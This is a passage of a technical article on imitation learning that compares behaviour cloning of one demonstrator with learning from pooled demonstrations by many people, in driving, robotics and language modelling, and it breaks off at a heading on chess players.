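# Imitation learning from many human demonstrators compared with behaviour cloning of one

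## Imitation from one demonstrator and from many

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from records of someone else performing it. Nobody has to write down what counts as doing the task well, which helps with tasks such as driving or grasping a can that are much easier to demonstrate than to specify. A *demonstrator* is a person or program whose recorded actions serve as training data. Research papers often call demonstrators "experts", regardless of how skilled they are. The *imitator* is the model that learns to reproduce the actions.

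Classical imitation learning copies one demonstrator. Language models and many recent robot controllers instead train on the pooled behaviour of many people, usually with no record of who did what. The usual terminology makes this change easy to miss. For example, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the field as learning from "1...N proficient agents" and then calls all N of them together "the expert". We need to understand the one-person case before we can judge whether N people can be treated as one.

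### Copying one driver

Suppose someone drives a car while a computer records the camera image and the steering. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the camera image, and the *action* is the steering direction the driver chose. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. One recorded drive from start to finish is a *trajectory*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon* H. A ten-minute drive with five steering decisions a second has H = 3,000.

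Grading a drive also requires a *reward*, such as one point for every step on which the car stays in its lane. The *return* is the sum of these points and lies between 0 and a maximum R. J(π) is the average return of a car that follows π. The imitator never receives the points. They matter only afterwards, for measuring how far the imitator's J falls short of the demonstrator's.

*Behaviour cloning* treats the whole problem as supervised learning, with states as inputs and recorded actions as the right answers. Given n trajectories and a class Π of policies that the model can express, training picks

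$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} -\log \pi(a_h^k \mid s_h^k),$$

where $s_h^k$ and $a_h^k$ are the state and action at step h of trajectory k. The quantity inside the sums is the *log loss*. If the model gave the recorded turn a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22; if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The heaviest penalty therefore falls on a model that all but ruled out something the demonstrator did. Squared error or a plain count of mismatches would also make this behaviour cloning, but log loss has a property the others lack. Adding logarithms along a drive gives the logarithm of a product, so the minimiser is the policy under which the recorded drives, taken whole, are most probable. (The road and the car contribute to that probability too, but equally for every policy, so their part drops out.)

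Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network was trained on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled with the correct steering curvature, rather than on a person's driving. For a later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau had someone drive the van at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes while the network trained on the current 30-by-32-pixel image and the person's steering direction. Afterwards the network could drive that stretch, and parts of the road not included in its training, at up to 20 miles per hour.

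In *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, Urbančič and Bratko (1995) credit the British AI researcher Donald Michie with proposing and naming behavioural cloning. Michie also co-wrote *Learning to Fly* with Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992). They turned logs of people flying a simulator into decision trees that served as an autopilot.

Language modelling looks like a different activity, but the procedure is the same. Let the state be the prompt x together with every token (word or word fragment) written so far, let the action be the next token, and let the environment do nothing except append that token to the text. The objective above then becomes

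$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h^k \mid x^k, a_{1:h-1}^k),$$

which is next-token prediction, the standard way of pre-training a language model. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the equivalence in this form, as a special case of behaviour cloning. The people who wrote the training text are the demonstrators, and a document of 2,000 tokens is a trajectory with H = 2,000. One difference from the van will matter a good deal: the van's network steered from the current image alone, whereas the state of a language model contains the whole history.

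### How small errors compound

Supervised learning usually assumes that test inputs resemble training inputs. An imitator breaks that assumption because its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose a slight steering error makes the car drift half a metre to the right. The human driver kept to the middle, so no recorded image looks like the view from there, and the network's output is less reliable. Another error is now more likely than the first one was, and it may carry the car further out, to views that resemble the training images even less, a process called *compounding error*.

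Pomerleau recognised this problem in 1988, warning that training on accurate driving is not enough and that the network also needs examples of recovery. He generated these with software that shifted each camera image up to seven steps left and seven steps right, a quarter of a metre at a time, and corrected the steering target for each shift. Each real image thus yielded fifteen training examples. The method worked, but it relied on knowing how the road would look from each shifted position and how a driver should steer there, and few tasks have geometry that makes both so easy to work out.

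More data of the same kind does not always help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested this in a kart-racing game set on a floating track that the kart can fall off. They trained a linear controller to imitate a human player's steering and counted its falls per lap. Training on more of the human's laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained almost no examples of recovering from mistakes.

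Their alternative, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), is the classical remedy. It starts with ordinary cloning. Then the imitator drives, and the demonstrator supplies the action they would have taken in each state the imitator reached, including the bad ones. These state-action pairs join the dataset, a new imitator trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In the kart game, with one lap of new data per round, the imitator almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

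The benefit of interactive correction depends on the task. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, trained imitators to assign arriving patients to physicians, with optimisation programs as demonstrators. Interactive correction gave meaningful gains mainly when the demonstrating program had information about future arrivals that the imitator lacked, and otherwise a single round of cloning did well. In the analysis that Ross and colleagues use, the worst-case harm from compounding errors grows with the square of the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that log loss can remove much of that growth under suitable conditions.

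DAgger also needs a demonstrator who is still available to answer questions. A driver in a research project may be available, but the author of a 2009 forum post is not. Even if someone found that author, it would be strange to ask what they would have written after a sentence the model generated. For most pooled data, the learner therefore has only the recorded actions.

### What the one-demonstrator setting assumes

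The standard set-up, as Foster and colleagues state it, makes three assumptions. First, all n trajectories come from a single fixed policy, π*. Second, the class Π contains π*, a condition called *realizability*, which means that some setting of the model's parameters would reproduce the demonstrator exactly. Third, π* is a function of the same state that the imitator receives, so the imitator has access to whatever the demonstrator reacted to. This last assumption is easy to overlook because the notation uses the same symbol for the state in both policies.

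The assumptions do not require the demonstrator to be competent. Foster and colleagues stress that π* is arbitrary and need not be optimal. A consistently mediocre driver satisfies the assumptions, and the imitator's target is then to match that driver's performance.

Even one person doesn't follow a completely fixed policy, because people tire, get distracted and improve with practice. Bain and Sammut (2001) report in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* that any pilot's logs in the flight-simulator work contained spurious actions due to inconsistency and inattention. The decision-tree program apparently pruned most of these, and the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. One person's lapses can therefore behave like noise around a stable policy, which a learner can smooth out. Differences between people are harder to smooth out because they are systematic.

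### Pooled data, and four ways in which people differ

Suppose demonstrator i follows policy π_i and contributes a share w_i of the trajectories, which are then shuffled together without a record of who produced each one. The data come from a *mixture policy*, which picks demonstrator i with probability w_i at the start of each episode and follows π_i to the end. How much this differs from the single-demonstrator setting depends on the ways in which the demonstrators differ.

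**Skill.** *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) released robot-manipulation datasets, including a multi-human collection that later work still uses. According to *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), six people at three levels of proficiency (experienced, adequate and inexperienced) steered a robot arm remotely, and each contributed 50 demonstrations per task, so every w_i is 1/6. The tasks include lifting a small cube and putting a drink can in a bin. All 300 demonstrations per task succeed, so a return that counts only success would give them all the same score. The differences in skill are in the detours and clumsy movements before the task is completed.

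Six operators do not follow a single fixed policy, so there is no longer a single standard for judging the imitator. With one demonstrator, "as good as the demonstrator" meant matching J(π*). With six, it could mean matching either the average of the J(π_i), weighted by the operators' shares, or the best of them. An imitator that meets the first standard may fall well short of the second.

Equally skilled people can do the same task in different styles. In the flight-simulator study, three people flew the same prescribed route 30 times each, producing about 90,000 recorded events in all. To hold a steady altitude, a pilot can adjust the throttle, since higher speed increases lift, or make regular small corrections with the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down. Bain and Sammut call the throttle the preferred method, but both methods keep the aircraft level. Because of such differences,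 the researchers built a separate autopilot from each pilot's logs instead of pooling them.

It was probably a wise precaution. Their program learned a separate decision tree for each control, so an autopilot trained on pooled data could have applied both corrections at once, or neither. The assumption of a single fixed policy fails again, but this time the pilots could all be equally skilled, and discarding weaker demonstrators would not help.

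**Goal.** Two people may also want different things. Suppose two letters to a local newspaper both begin "The council's plan for the new ring road", but one writer supports the road and the other wants to stop it. The state is identical up to that point, and the next words differ because of a goal that the text has not yet revealed. The same problem can occur in driving. Pomerleau reported in 1988 that at a fork in the road the network might produce two widely different travel directions, one for each branch, and that the steering often oscillated between them. Nothing in the input indicated which branch the trip required, so the ambiguity arose even though no drivers had disagreed in the training set.

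Each driver here may be consistent given a destination, but a single policy that depends only on the recorded state fails to capture their behaviour. Adding the destination to the state would fix this. In principle, adding the demonstrator's identity would do the same for differences in skill and style, if the dataset includes it.

Without names, one can still keep the classical picture by treating the mixture policy as "the demonstrator". This is formally legitimate, but it makes realizability harder to satisfy. A pilot who used the throttle a minute ago will probably use it again, so the next action under the mixture policy depends on earlier events in the flight, which may not be recoverable from the current instrument readings. A policy class without memory then cannot represent the mixture, even if it can represent every pilot separately. Rohatgi and colleagues list this mismatch between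 a history-dependent demonstrator and a model that reads only the current state among the ways in which realizability fails in practice. They also note that, for text, a model of limited capacity may be too small to represent the distribution of everything on the internet. A sequence model avoids the first problem because it reads the whole history, but it does not necessarily avoid the second.

**Information.** The last difference is in what the demonstrator knows about the situation. Ross and colleagues also trained an imitator to play Super Mario Bros., using a planning program as the demonstrator. The planner had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate exactly what each button press would do. The imitator received only a grid of 22 by 22 cells around Mario, a short history of recent frames and actions, and a few facts about Mario. The planner could therefore jump because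 of something that those inputs did not contain. In pooled human data, the gap between what the demonstrator and the imitator know varies from one person to the next. For example, one person writing about a football match may have been in the stadium, while another only read the score.

This breaks the assumption of shared inputs, which is a different problem from an unstated goal. An imitator that takes either branch of the fork still does what some driver wanted, but one that copies the planner's jump without the information that justified it may jump into a gap.

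## What is learned when several people's actions are pooled

Even when all the demonstrators see what the imitator will see and differ only in how they act, training on their pooled actions can produce an imitator that acts like none of them. Whether it does depends on the loss and on the kinds of output the model can express.

### Two drivers and a parked lorry

A car approaches a lorry parked in the middle of a wide road. Driver A always steers left, which counts as action −1, and driver B always steers right, +1. Each supplies half of the recordings. Both get past safely, while a car that steers 0 hits the lorry. Roboticists call such actions *multimodal*: the same situation has several distinct good actions, with bad ones between them. Each cluster of good actions is a *mode*. (The word has nothing to do with "multimodal" models that handle both images and text.)

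A model that outputs a single number a and trains on squared error pays, on average,

$$\tfrac12 (a+1)^2 + \tfrac12 (a-1)^2 = a^2 + 1,$$

which is smallest at a = 0. The imitator drives into the lorry, and more recordings of the same kind only make it settle on 0 more firmly. If A had supplied 70% of the recordings, the best single number would be −0.4, a gentler swerve than either driver ever made. In general, squared error extracts the mean of the recorded actions in each state. Absolute error is no safer here, because every value between −1 and +1 has the same average error of 1.

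Now let the model choose among three discrete actions (left, straight and right) and train it on log loss. If it gives left probability p and right probability q, it pays −½ log p − ½ log q. Any probability that goes to "straight" has to come out of p or q, so the minimum is at p = q = ½. With a 70/30 pool the model would learn 70/30. To see why this holds generally, write $\bar\pi$ for the proportions of actions in the pool. The average log loss in a state s then splits into two parts:

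$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s) = \underbrace{-\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\log \bar\pi(a \mid s)}_{\text{fixed by the data}} + \underbrace{\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\bar\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}}_{\text{zero only if } \pi = \bar\pi}.$$

The model can reduce only the second part (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and it does so by reproducing the proportions.

Log loss can fail in the same way as squared error when the model can express only a single bell curve. Squared error is log loss for a bell curve of fixed width, since the negative logarithm of a bell curve centred on μ is (a − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Letting the model choose the width as well does not help much. For the two drivers, the best single bell curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its most probable action is still to hit the lorry. The failure is one of realizability, because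 a curve with one peak cannot represent a pool of actions with two.

Averaging different people's actions can do harm when the actions in between are bad, as at Pomerleau's fork in the road, although Machado and Antonelo (2026) note in *Diffusion-2BC* that a finite network trained on squared error may settle on one mode instead of the average. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) attributes the problem in remotely operated robots directly to pooling, because operators have different preferences. Averaging is harmless, however, if the actions in between are also good, as when one person drives at 48 kilometres per hour, another at 52, and the imitator at 50.

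### Output models that keep both modes

Language models largely avoid the averaging problem because tokens are discrete, so there is no word halfway between "support" and "oppose" to output. Steering angles and joint positions are continuous, so robotics researchers have had to build models that can output distributions with several peaks. Most of these models now predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, instead of a single action.

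The simplest method, borrowed from language models, divides each control's range into bins. With 21 bins between −1 and +1, the network gives each bin a probability, and training applies log loss to the bin that contains the recorded action. The robot then samples a bin and executes its centre, which makes its actions coarse. When there are several controls, separate bins can also break up actions that belong together, as Machado and Antonelo point out. If demonstrator A brakes and steers left while demonstrator B accelerates and steers right, a model that samples pedal and steering independently will sometimes accelerate while steering left. Behavior Transformers reduce the coarseness by first choosing a cluster of actions and then using another network to refine the choice within it.

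A *mixture density* keeps the action continuous. For each state the network outputs K bell curves, with weights α, centres μ and widths σ, and training minimises the negative logarithm of

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k(s)\, \mathcal N\big(a;\, \mu_k(s), \sigma_k^2(s)\big).$$

In the lorry example, with K = 2, the weights become ½ and ½, and the centres −1 and +1. The robot draws one of the curves according to the weights, then draws an action from that curve. Executing the mean of the whole mixture would cause the collision again. The designer has to choose K, and if K is too small, one curve may have to cover two modes.

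*Latent-variable* policies let training decide what distinguishes the modes. They introduce a hidden code z that has no label in the data. During training, an encoder q maps the recorded action and the state to a code, and a decoder π tries to reconstruct the action from the code and the state. When the robot acts there is no recorded action to encode, so it draws z from a third distribution, the prior p(z | s), and decodes that. Training must therefore keep the encoder's codes close to the prior, and the loss has two terms:

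$$\mathbb E\big[-\log \pi(a \mid z, s)\big] + \beta\, D(q, p).$$

The first term measures reconstruction, D measures the gap between encoder and prior, and β sets the weight on that gap. At the lorry, z needs to carry one bit, left or right. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, prove that recovering K equally likely modes without error requires at least log K of information about the action in z. They also show that, with the usual choice of D, the information z can hold shrinks at least as fast as 1/β. Above some value of β, z can no longer carry the left-or-right bit, and the decoder has to guess from the state alone. They expect this method's default of β = 10 in ACT, a robot policy that predicts action chunks, to yield policies with one mode. If β is lowered, however, the prior may produce codes on which the decoder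 never trained.

An energy-based policy uses a network that scores a candidate action for a given state, so two separate actions can both score well. The robot then has to search for a high-scoring action each time it moves.

*Diffusion* policies learn to remove noise. In the version that Machado and Antonelo use, each training step takes a recorded action $a_0$, picks a random noise level t and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

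$$a_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, a_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as t increases. The network receives the noisy action, the noise level and features of the current observation, and predicts ε. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until an action remains.

*Flow* policies simplify the path between noise and action to a straight line. Each training step draws noise z and a time t between 0 and 1, computes the point x = ta + (1 − t)z, where a is the demonstrated action, and trains a network b to predict the direction a − z from x, t and the observation. To act, the robot draws new noise z and follows b in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1.

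Both methods train on squared error, which seems to invite the averaging they are meant to avoid. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, explain that the averaging does happen, but to the directions at each intermediate point, and that the random start supplies the choice between modes. The lorry example is small enough to work out. For recorded actions of −1 and +1 in equal numbers, the ideal direction at point x and time t is

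$$b_t(x) = \frac{\tanh\!\big(t x/(1-t)^2\big) - x}{1-t}.$$

At t = 0 the tanh term is zero and every point moves towards 0. As t grows, the term becomes steeper around zero and pulls positive points towards +1 and negative points towards −1. Half of the starting noise lies on each side of zero, so the policy passes the lorry on each side half of the time. Only a point that starts at exactly z = 0 stays there and leads to a crash.

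A real network's output cannot jump from one mode to the other, so a band of starting points around zero also ends up between the modes. Datres and colleagues prove that the number of modes to which a sampler can give appreciable probability is limited by its steepness (how fast its output can change as the noise changes) relative to the distance between modes. They then trained flow policies on four simulated navigation tasks with known numbers of routes. The policies succeeded in 100% of runs on the task with 2 routes and 99% on the task with 4. On the two tasks with 16 routes, they found nearly all of the routes but succeeded in only 47% and 41% of runs, and about half of the noise interpolated between routes produced invalid paths.

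Repeated denoising is also slow, often too slow for humanoid robots according to *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*. That paper's policy instead generates several candidate actions and learns to choose among them, which keeps inference fast. Jia and colleagues argue that a task needs randomness only at junctions, which make up a small part of it. Their policy blends the starting noise with the robot's own recent actions and learns how much noise to use at each moment. In four real-world tasks, it cut the delay by 83% compared with ordinary flow matching and raised the average success rate by 16.67%. Machado and Antonelo keep the noise but add a plain regression loss during training. On a small multimodal benchmark called Claw, this reduced the error by about 10% compared with diffusion alone and by 85% compared with regression alone, so the two losses can complement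 each other.

### What a clone without memory learns

If the output model can represent any distribution over actions and the policy sees only the current state, we can say exactly which distribution the policy learns from a pool of demonstrators.

Let $d_i^h(s)$ be the probability that demonstrator i is in state s at step h. Among the pooled trajectories, a fraction $\sum_i w_i d_i^h(s)$ is in s at that step, and a fraction $\sum_i w_i d_i^h(s)\pi_i(a \mid s)$ is there and continues with action a. Log loss reproduces proportions, so the best memoryless policy is the second fraction divided by the first:

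$$\bar\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^h(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_j w_j\, d_j^h(s)}.$$

*Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula with visits added up over the whole episode. The formula is Bayes' rule, so the weight on demonstrator i in state s is the probability that a trajectory found in s came from i.

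This weight can differ a great deal from w_i. Suppose drivers A and B each contribute 100 trajectories. A reaches a junction in 90 of them and turns left, while B reaches it in 10 and turns right. The pool contains 100 decisions at the junction, 90 of them left turns, so the clone turns left 90% of the time even though both drivers supplied equal amounts of data. The same effect is less welcome on the verge of the road, where careful drivers seldom end up, because most of what the clone learns about the verge comes from careless drivers.

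That may look like a bias that someone ought to correct by giving A and B an equal say at the junction. In fact the uneven weights are exactly what makes the clone visit states, and take actions in them, as often as the pool did. The proof is by induction over time steps. Let $D_h(s)$ be the probability that the clone is in s at step h. The claim is that

$$D_h(s) = \sum_i w_i\, d_i^h(s) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ and } s.$$

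At h = 1 the claim holds because the clone and the demonstrators start from the same distribution of states. Suppose that it holds at step h. The probability that the clone is in s and takes action a is $D_h(s)\,\bar\pi_h(a \mid s)$. Here $D_h(s)$ equals the denominator of the formula for the clone, so the two cancel and leave $\sum_i w_i d_i^h(s)\pi_i(a \mid s)$, the frequency in the pool. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with a probability P(s′ | s, a) that does not depend on who acted. Adding up all the ways of arriving in s′ gives

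$$D_{h+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_i w_i\, d_i^h(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i\, d_i^{h+1}(s'),$$

which is the claim at step h + 1.

The return follows directly. If the total reward is a sum of rewards r(s, a) for single steps, its average depends only on how often each pair of state and action occurs. The clone and the pool have the same frequencies, so

$$J(\bar\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, J(\pi_i).$$

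A policy that perfectly clones a pool of demonstrators scores the average of their scores, weighted by how much data each one supplied. If an expert who always scores 1 supplies a third of the trajectories and a novice who always scores 0 supplies the rest, the clone scores one third on average.

In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove a more general theorem that covers infinite state spaces and demonstrators who act on memory. They apply it to a dataset recorded under N different policies, which they treat as if a single mixture of those policies had generated it. A memoryless clone therefore earns as much reward as the mixture policy, even when it cannot represent that policy.

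The argument requires that the imitator start where the demonstrators started and see the full state. If part of the state is hidden, the next state may depend on something that differs systematically between the drivers, in which case P(s′ | s, a) is not the same for everyone and the argument fails.

The state also has to include the time, at least when a clock ends the episode. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, a task has one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop", and the demonstrator always continues nine times and then stops. A clone that doesn't observe the time learns to stop with probability 1/10 at every step. If only "stop" ends an episode, the clone's episodes still last ten steps on average, and its average totals of both actions match the demonstrator's. But if the experimenter also ends any episode that reaches ten steps, the clone's average falls to about 6.5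 steps and the totals no longer match.

The result also applies only to an ideal clone, one that fits the pooled proportions exactly and samples from them. It does not cover a clone trained on squared error. Both drivers score 1 for passing the lorry, but that clone steers 0 and scores 0. The result also does not cover a clone that always takes its most probable action, since that clone would turn left every time at the junction.

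Even when every condition holds, the clone loses consistency within an episode. On a road with ten traffic islands in a row, A might always pass on the left and B always on the right. The road brings the car back to the centre between islands, so the current state doesn't show which side it took last time. The clone therefore chooses afresh at every island. On average, it keeps to one side throughout in only 2 of 1,024 runs, although both drivers did so every time. Laroche and colleagues show that the clone can produce any trajectory the original policy can, but it can also produce new ones, as it does here in almost every run.

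If each pass on the left earns one point, A scores 10, B scores 0 and the clone scores 5 on average, which matches the formula. But the mixture policy always scores either 10 or 0, while the clone usually scores near 5. If the reward is instead a single point for keeping to the same side all the way, it is not a sum over separate states and actions, so the guarantee does not apply. Both drivers would then score 1 every time, while the clone would almost never score. A model given the history can avoid this loss by staying on the side it has already taken.

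### Regression often works anyway

The most careful comparison so far, *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025), found that regression mostly doesn't fail badly on human demonstrations, although the lorry example suggests it should. It tested flow policies against regression on 28 common benchmarks. Earlier comparisons had usually given the generative policy a more modern network as well. Pan and colleagues removed that difference by setting the flow network's noise and time inputs to zero, which turns it into a regression model with the same architecture. They did this for three architectures with three random seeds each, and for π₀, a large pre-trained robot model that they fine-tuned on the 130 simulated tasks of LIBERO. Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks. These tasks required high precision, such as inserting a part, and were not the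 ones usually considered multimodal.

The researchers ran three further checks on whether the flow policies had learned several modes. First, they sampled many actions in states where they most expected a split. In Push-T, for instance, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and the left and right routes are equally good at the block's axis of symmetry. The samples formed a single cluster. Second, they replaced the random starting noise with z = 0, and third, they executed the average of 64 sampled actions. In the lorry example, either change would cause a crash. In Push-T, the success rate was 0.97 with random noise, 0.97 with zero noise and 0.95 with the average. In Tool-Hang, one of the precision tasks, the rates were 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76.

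The third check removed randomness from the demonstrator. A trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero generated a new dataset, and both kinds of model trained on it. Flow still scored higher, at 0.72 to 0.64, but its lead had been 0.78 to 0.58 on the original human data, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8. Pan and colleagues call this narrowing slight and conclude that multimodality is not enough to explain the whole difference. Their conclusion follows, but variation in the human data could still account for a good part of the difference on that task. The new dataset may also have been easier in other respects, so it is hard to tell what caused the 12-point reduction.

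The researchers attribute the advantage to repeated computation. They built a policy with just two passes. The first predicts the action from the observation. During training, the second receives a blend of 90% action and 10% noise and predicts the action again. At run time, it receives the first pass's guess, scaled by 0.9, with no noise. Both passes predict an average, so this policy can't represent two modes, but it still matched flow. On LIBERO-10, the LIBERO subset with the lowest scores, it succeeded in 82.2% of trials, against 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression with squared error. Adding noise to a single pass brought no improvement over regression, and two passes without noise did worse than regression. The researchers suggest that the second pass corrects the first, and that training noise prepares it for imperfect guesses. In unfamiliar states, the two-pass and flow policies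 stay closer to the kinds of action that demonstrators took nearby, but the researchers say the reason is unknown.

On recordings of several people doing a task called Transport, the two-pass policy averaged 0.46 and the flow policy 0.40. Flow's ability to represent several modes gave it no visible advantage there.

People's different choices have so little effect because, as Pan and colleagues point out, robot observations have many dimensions and datasets have few demonstrations, so two conflicting actions are rarely paired with nearly the same observation. A regression model can then learn a function that switches sharply, going left for one image and right for a slightly different one. In a simulated kitchen where the demonstrators completed subtasks in various orders, deterministic policies produced about as many different orders over 1,000 runs as flow policies did. The deterministic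 policies' variety came from small differences between observations instead of random noise.

Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes per state directly from the data, by grouping similar observations, clustering the action chunks that followed, and counting the clusters. On synthetic tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes, the estimates were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92, so the method works where the answer is known. On standard benchmarks, the estimates were barely above one mode per state.

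| Dataset | Estimated modes, chunks of 10 actions | Estimated modes, chunks of 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping (real robot) | 1.47 | 2.27 |

These figures are averages over all the states in a dataset, so they could obscure the important states if Jia and colleagues are right that choices are concentrated at junctions. An average of 1.07 could mean that 7% of states have two modes and the rest have one, and those few states might determine whether an episode succeeds. Regression's good results on the simulated benchmarks make it less likely that such states matter there, but the average alone can't rule it out.

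The modes in the last row of the table are real. Datres and colleagues recorded the task on a surgical robot, with two distinct ways of grasping the tissue. Regression averaged the two and succeeded in 0% of trials. It also scored zero on all four synthetic navigation tasks. One of the latent-variable policies collapsed to a single way of grasping but still succeeded in 85% of trials. So to complete a task, it seems enough for a policy to avoid the bad actions between the modes, without reproducing every mode.

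That finding limits what success rates can show about a pool of many people. Pan and colleagues note that a robot controller needs only one action that works, whereas text and image generators are supposed to produce varied samples. A model trained on letters about the ring road could stop expressing the views of the road's opponents and still write excellent letters. Success rates on grasping or pushing cannot measure that kind of loss, or the inconsistency of a clone that changes sides at every traffic island.

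Neither study varied the number of demonstrators while holding the rest fixed. If sparse data explain why conflicts are rare, thousands of people acting in similar scenes should make them more common. Pan and colleagues leave open the questions of multi-task multimodality and large-scale pre-training, and Datres and colleagues leave open the question of large real-robot datasets. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that multimodality isn't the main difficulty on today's standard benchmarks, but only weak evidence about what happens in much larger pools.

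### Different paths and different speeds

Some variety among demonstrations is useful. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) measured how much the shapes of demonstrated paths differ and trained diffusion policies on sets with different amounts of variety. As variety increased, success often rose and then fell. Policies trained on nearly identical paths had little to guide them when a test began slightly off the usual route, much like the kart controller trained on near-identical laps. When the paths varied widely, the policy sometimes picked a wrong strategy or blended two incompatible ones, especially near contact with an object.

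Speed is a less obvious source of conflict. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) regard the different paths operators choose as meaningful strategies worth keeping, but the different speeds at which they move mostly as noise. Suppose two operators guide a robot hand along the same line from A to D. In the time covered by one action chunk, the slow operator reaches only B and the fast one reaches D. A model that predicts chunks therefore has two different targets for the same image.

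Shi and colleagues train a small separate network to predict, from the camera images, how far the hand should move during a chunk. This network uses squared error, so it learns the average speed for each kind of situation. Averaging is harmless here because a speed between two workable speeds also works, just as 50 kilometres per hour was a fine compromise between 48 and 52. For every training example, they then take as many recorded actions as are needed to cover the predicted distance, between half and one and a half times the normal chunk length, and resample them to the standard length. This preserves the path and removes most of the differences in speed. Using one speed for all movement would not work, because inserting a plug requires a slow phase and pouring requires pauses. Stretching every demonstration to the same duration would leave differences in speed within each episode.

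The researchers tested the method on GO-1, a robot model that they pre-trained on a tenth of AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million trajectories from a single type of robot. After fine-tuning, the model performed four tasks in three scenarios each, with ten trials per scenario. Each trial was scored between 0 and 1 for the steps completed.

| Data with speed differences removed | Pour water | Fold shorts | Make sandwich | Wipe table | Average |
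|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Pre-training only | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The rise from 0.46 to 0.53 equals the same model's gain from 2.5 times as much pre-training data. Treating only the fine-tuning data also helped a model pre-trained on the full collection, most clearly when there were few demonstrations. With 15 demonstrations, the sandwich score rose from 0.35 to 0.52 and the table-wiping score from 0.38 to 0.53.

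This is good evidence that inconsistent speed makes human demonstrations harder to learn from. It is weaker evidence about pooling, because one person's speed also varies between recordings, and the method removes that variation along with the differences between people. Shi and colleagues do not report a comparison between equal numbers of demonstrations from one operator and from many, which would separate the two sources of variation. They also exclude tasks such as table tennis, where the speed of a movement is part of the skill and a robot moving at the average of two people's speeds could miss the ball.

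## How a sequence model infers which demonstrator it is continuing

A sequence model reads the whole history of the episode, so it can avoid changing sides between traffic islands. One pass on the left is enough to identify driver A. Evidence is usually weaker than this, but the same reasoning applies, and it describes exactly what a perfectly trained sequence model would output.

### The ideal predictor

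Let $h_t$ be the history just before action t: all the states so far and all the earlier actions. For pooled data, the predictor with the lowest possible log loss is

$$P(a \mid h_t) = \sum_i P(i \mid h_t)\; \pi_i(a \mid h_t).$$

The factor $\pi_i(a \mid h_t)$ is the probability that demonstrator i would take action a at this point. The factor $P(i \mid h_t)$, called the *posterior*, is the share of demonstrator i among all pooled trajectories that begin with this history. Bayes' rule gives its value:

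$$P(i \mid h_t) = \frac{w_i \prod_{k<t} \pi_i(a_k \mid h_k)}{\sum_j w_j \prod_{k<t} \pi_j(a_k \mid h_k)}.$$

Each demonstrator starts with weight w_i and gains or loses weight with every action, depending on how probable that action was under their policy compared with the others'. The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel in the fraction if they do not depend on who acted.

The training data doesn't need demonstrator labels, because the proportions that a network learns under log loss already reflect who tends to produce each history. If 90% of the trajectories that open in a certain way come from A, then 90% of the actions that follow are A's. Any network that gets all the proportions right agrees with the formula, however it computes them, so it doesn't need an internal list of demonstrators. If two demonstrators always act alike, the history can't distinguish them, but the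 prediction is the same for either.

Theoretical work sometimes omits the posterior over demonstrators. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives each of k demonstrators a weight of 1/k on every input and leaves Bayesian weighting to future work. Equal weights suit unrelated questions, each answered by a randomly chosen person, but they suit a chess game less well because one person makes all of White's moves, and the early moves help predict the later ones.

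### Two chess players

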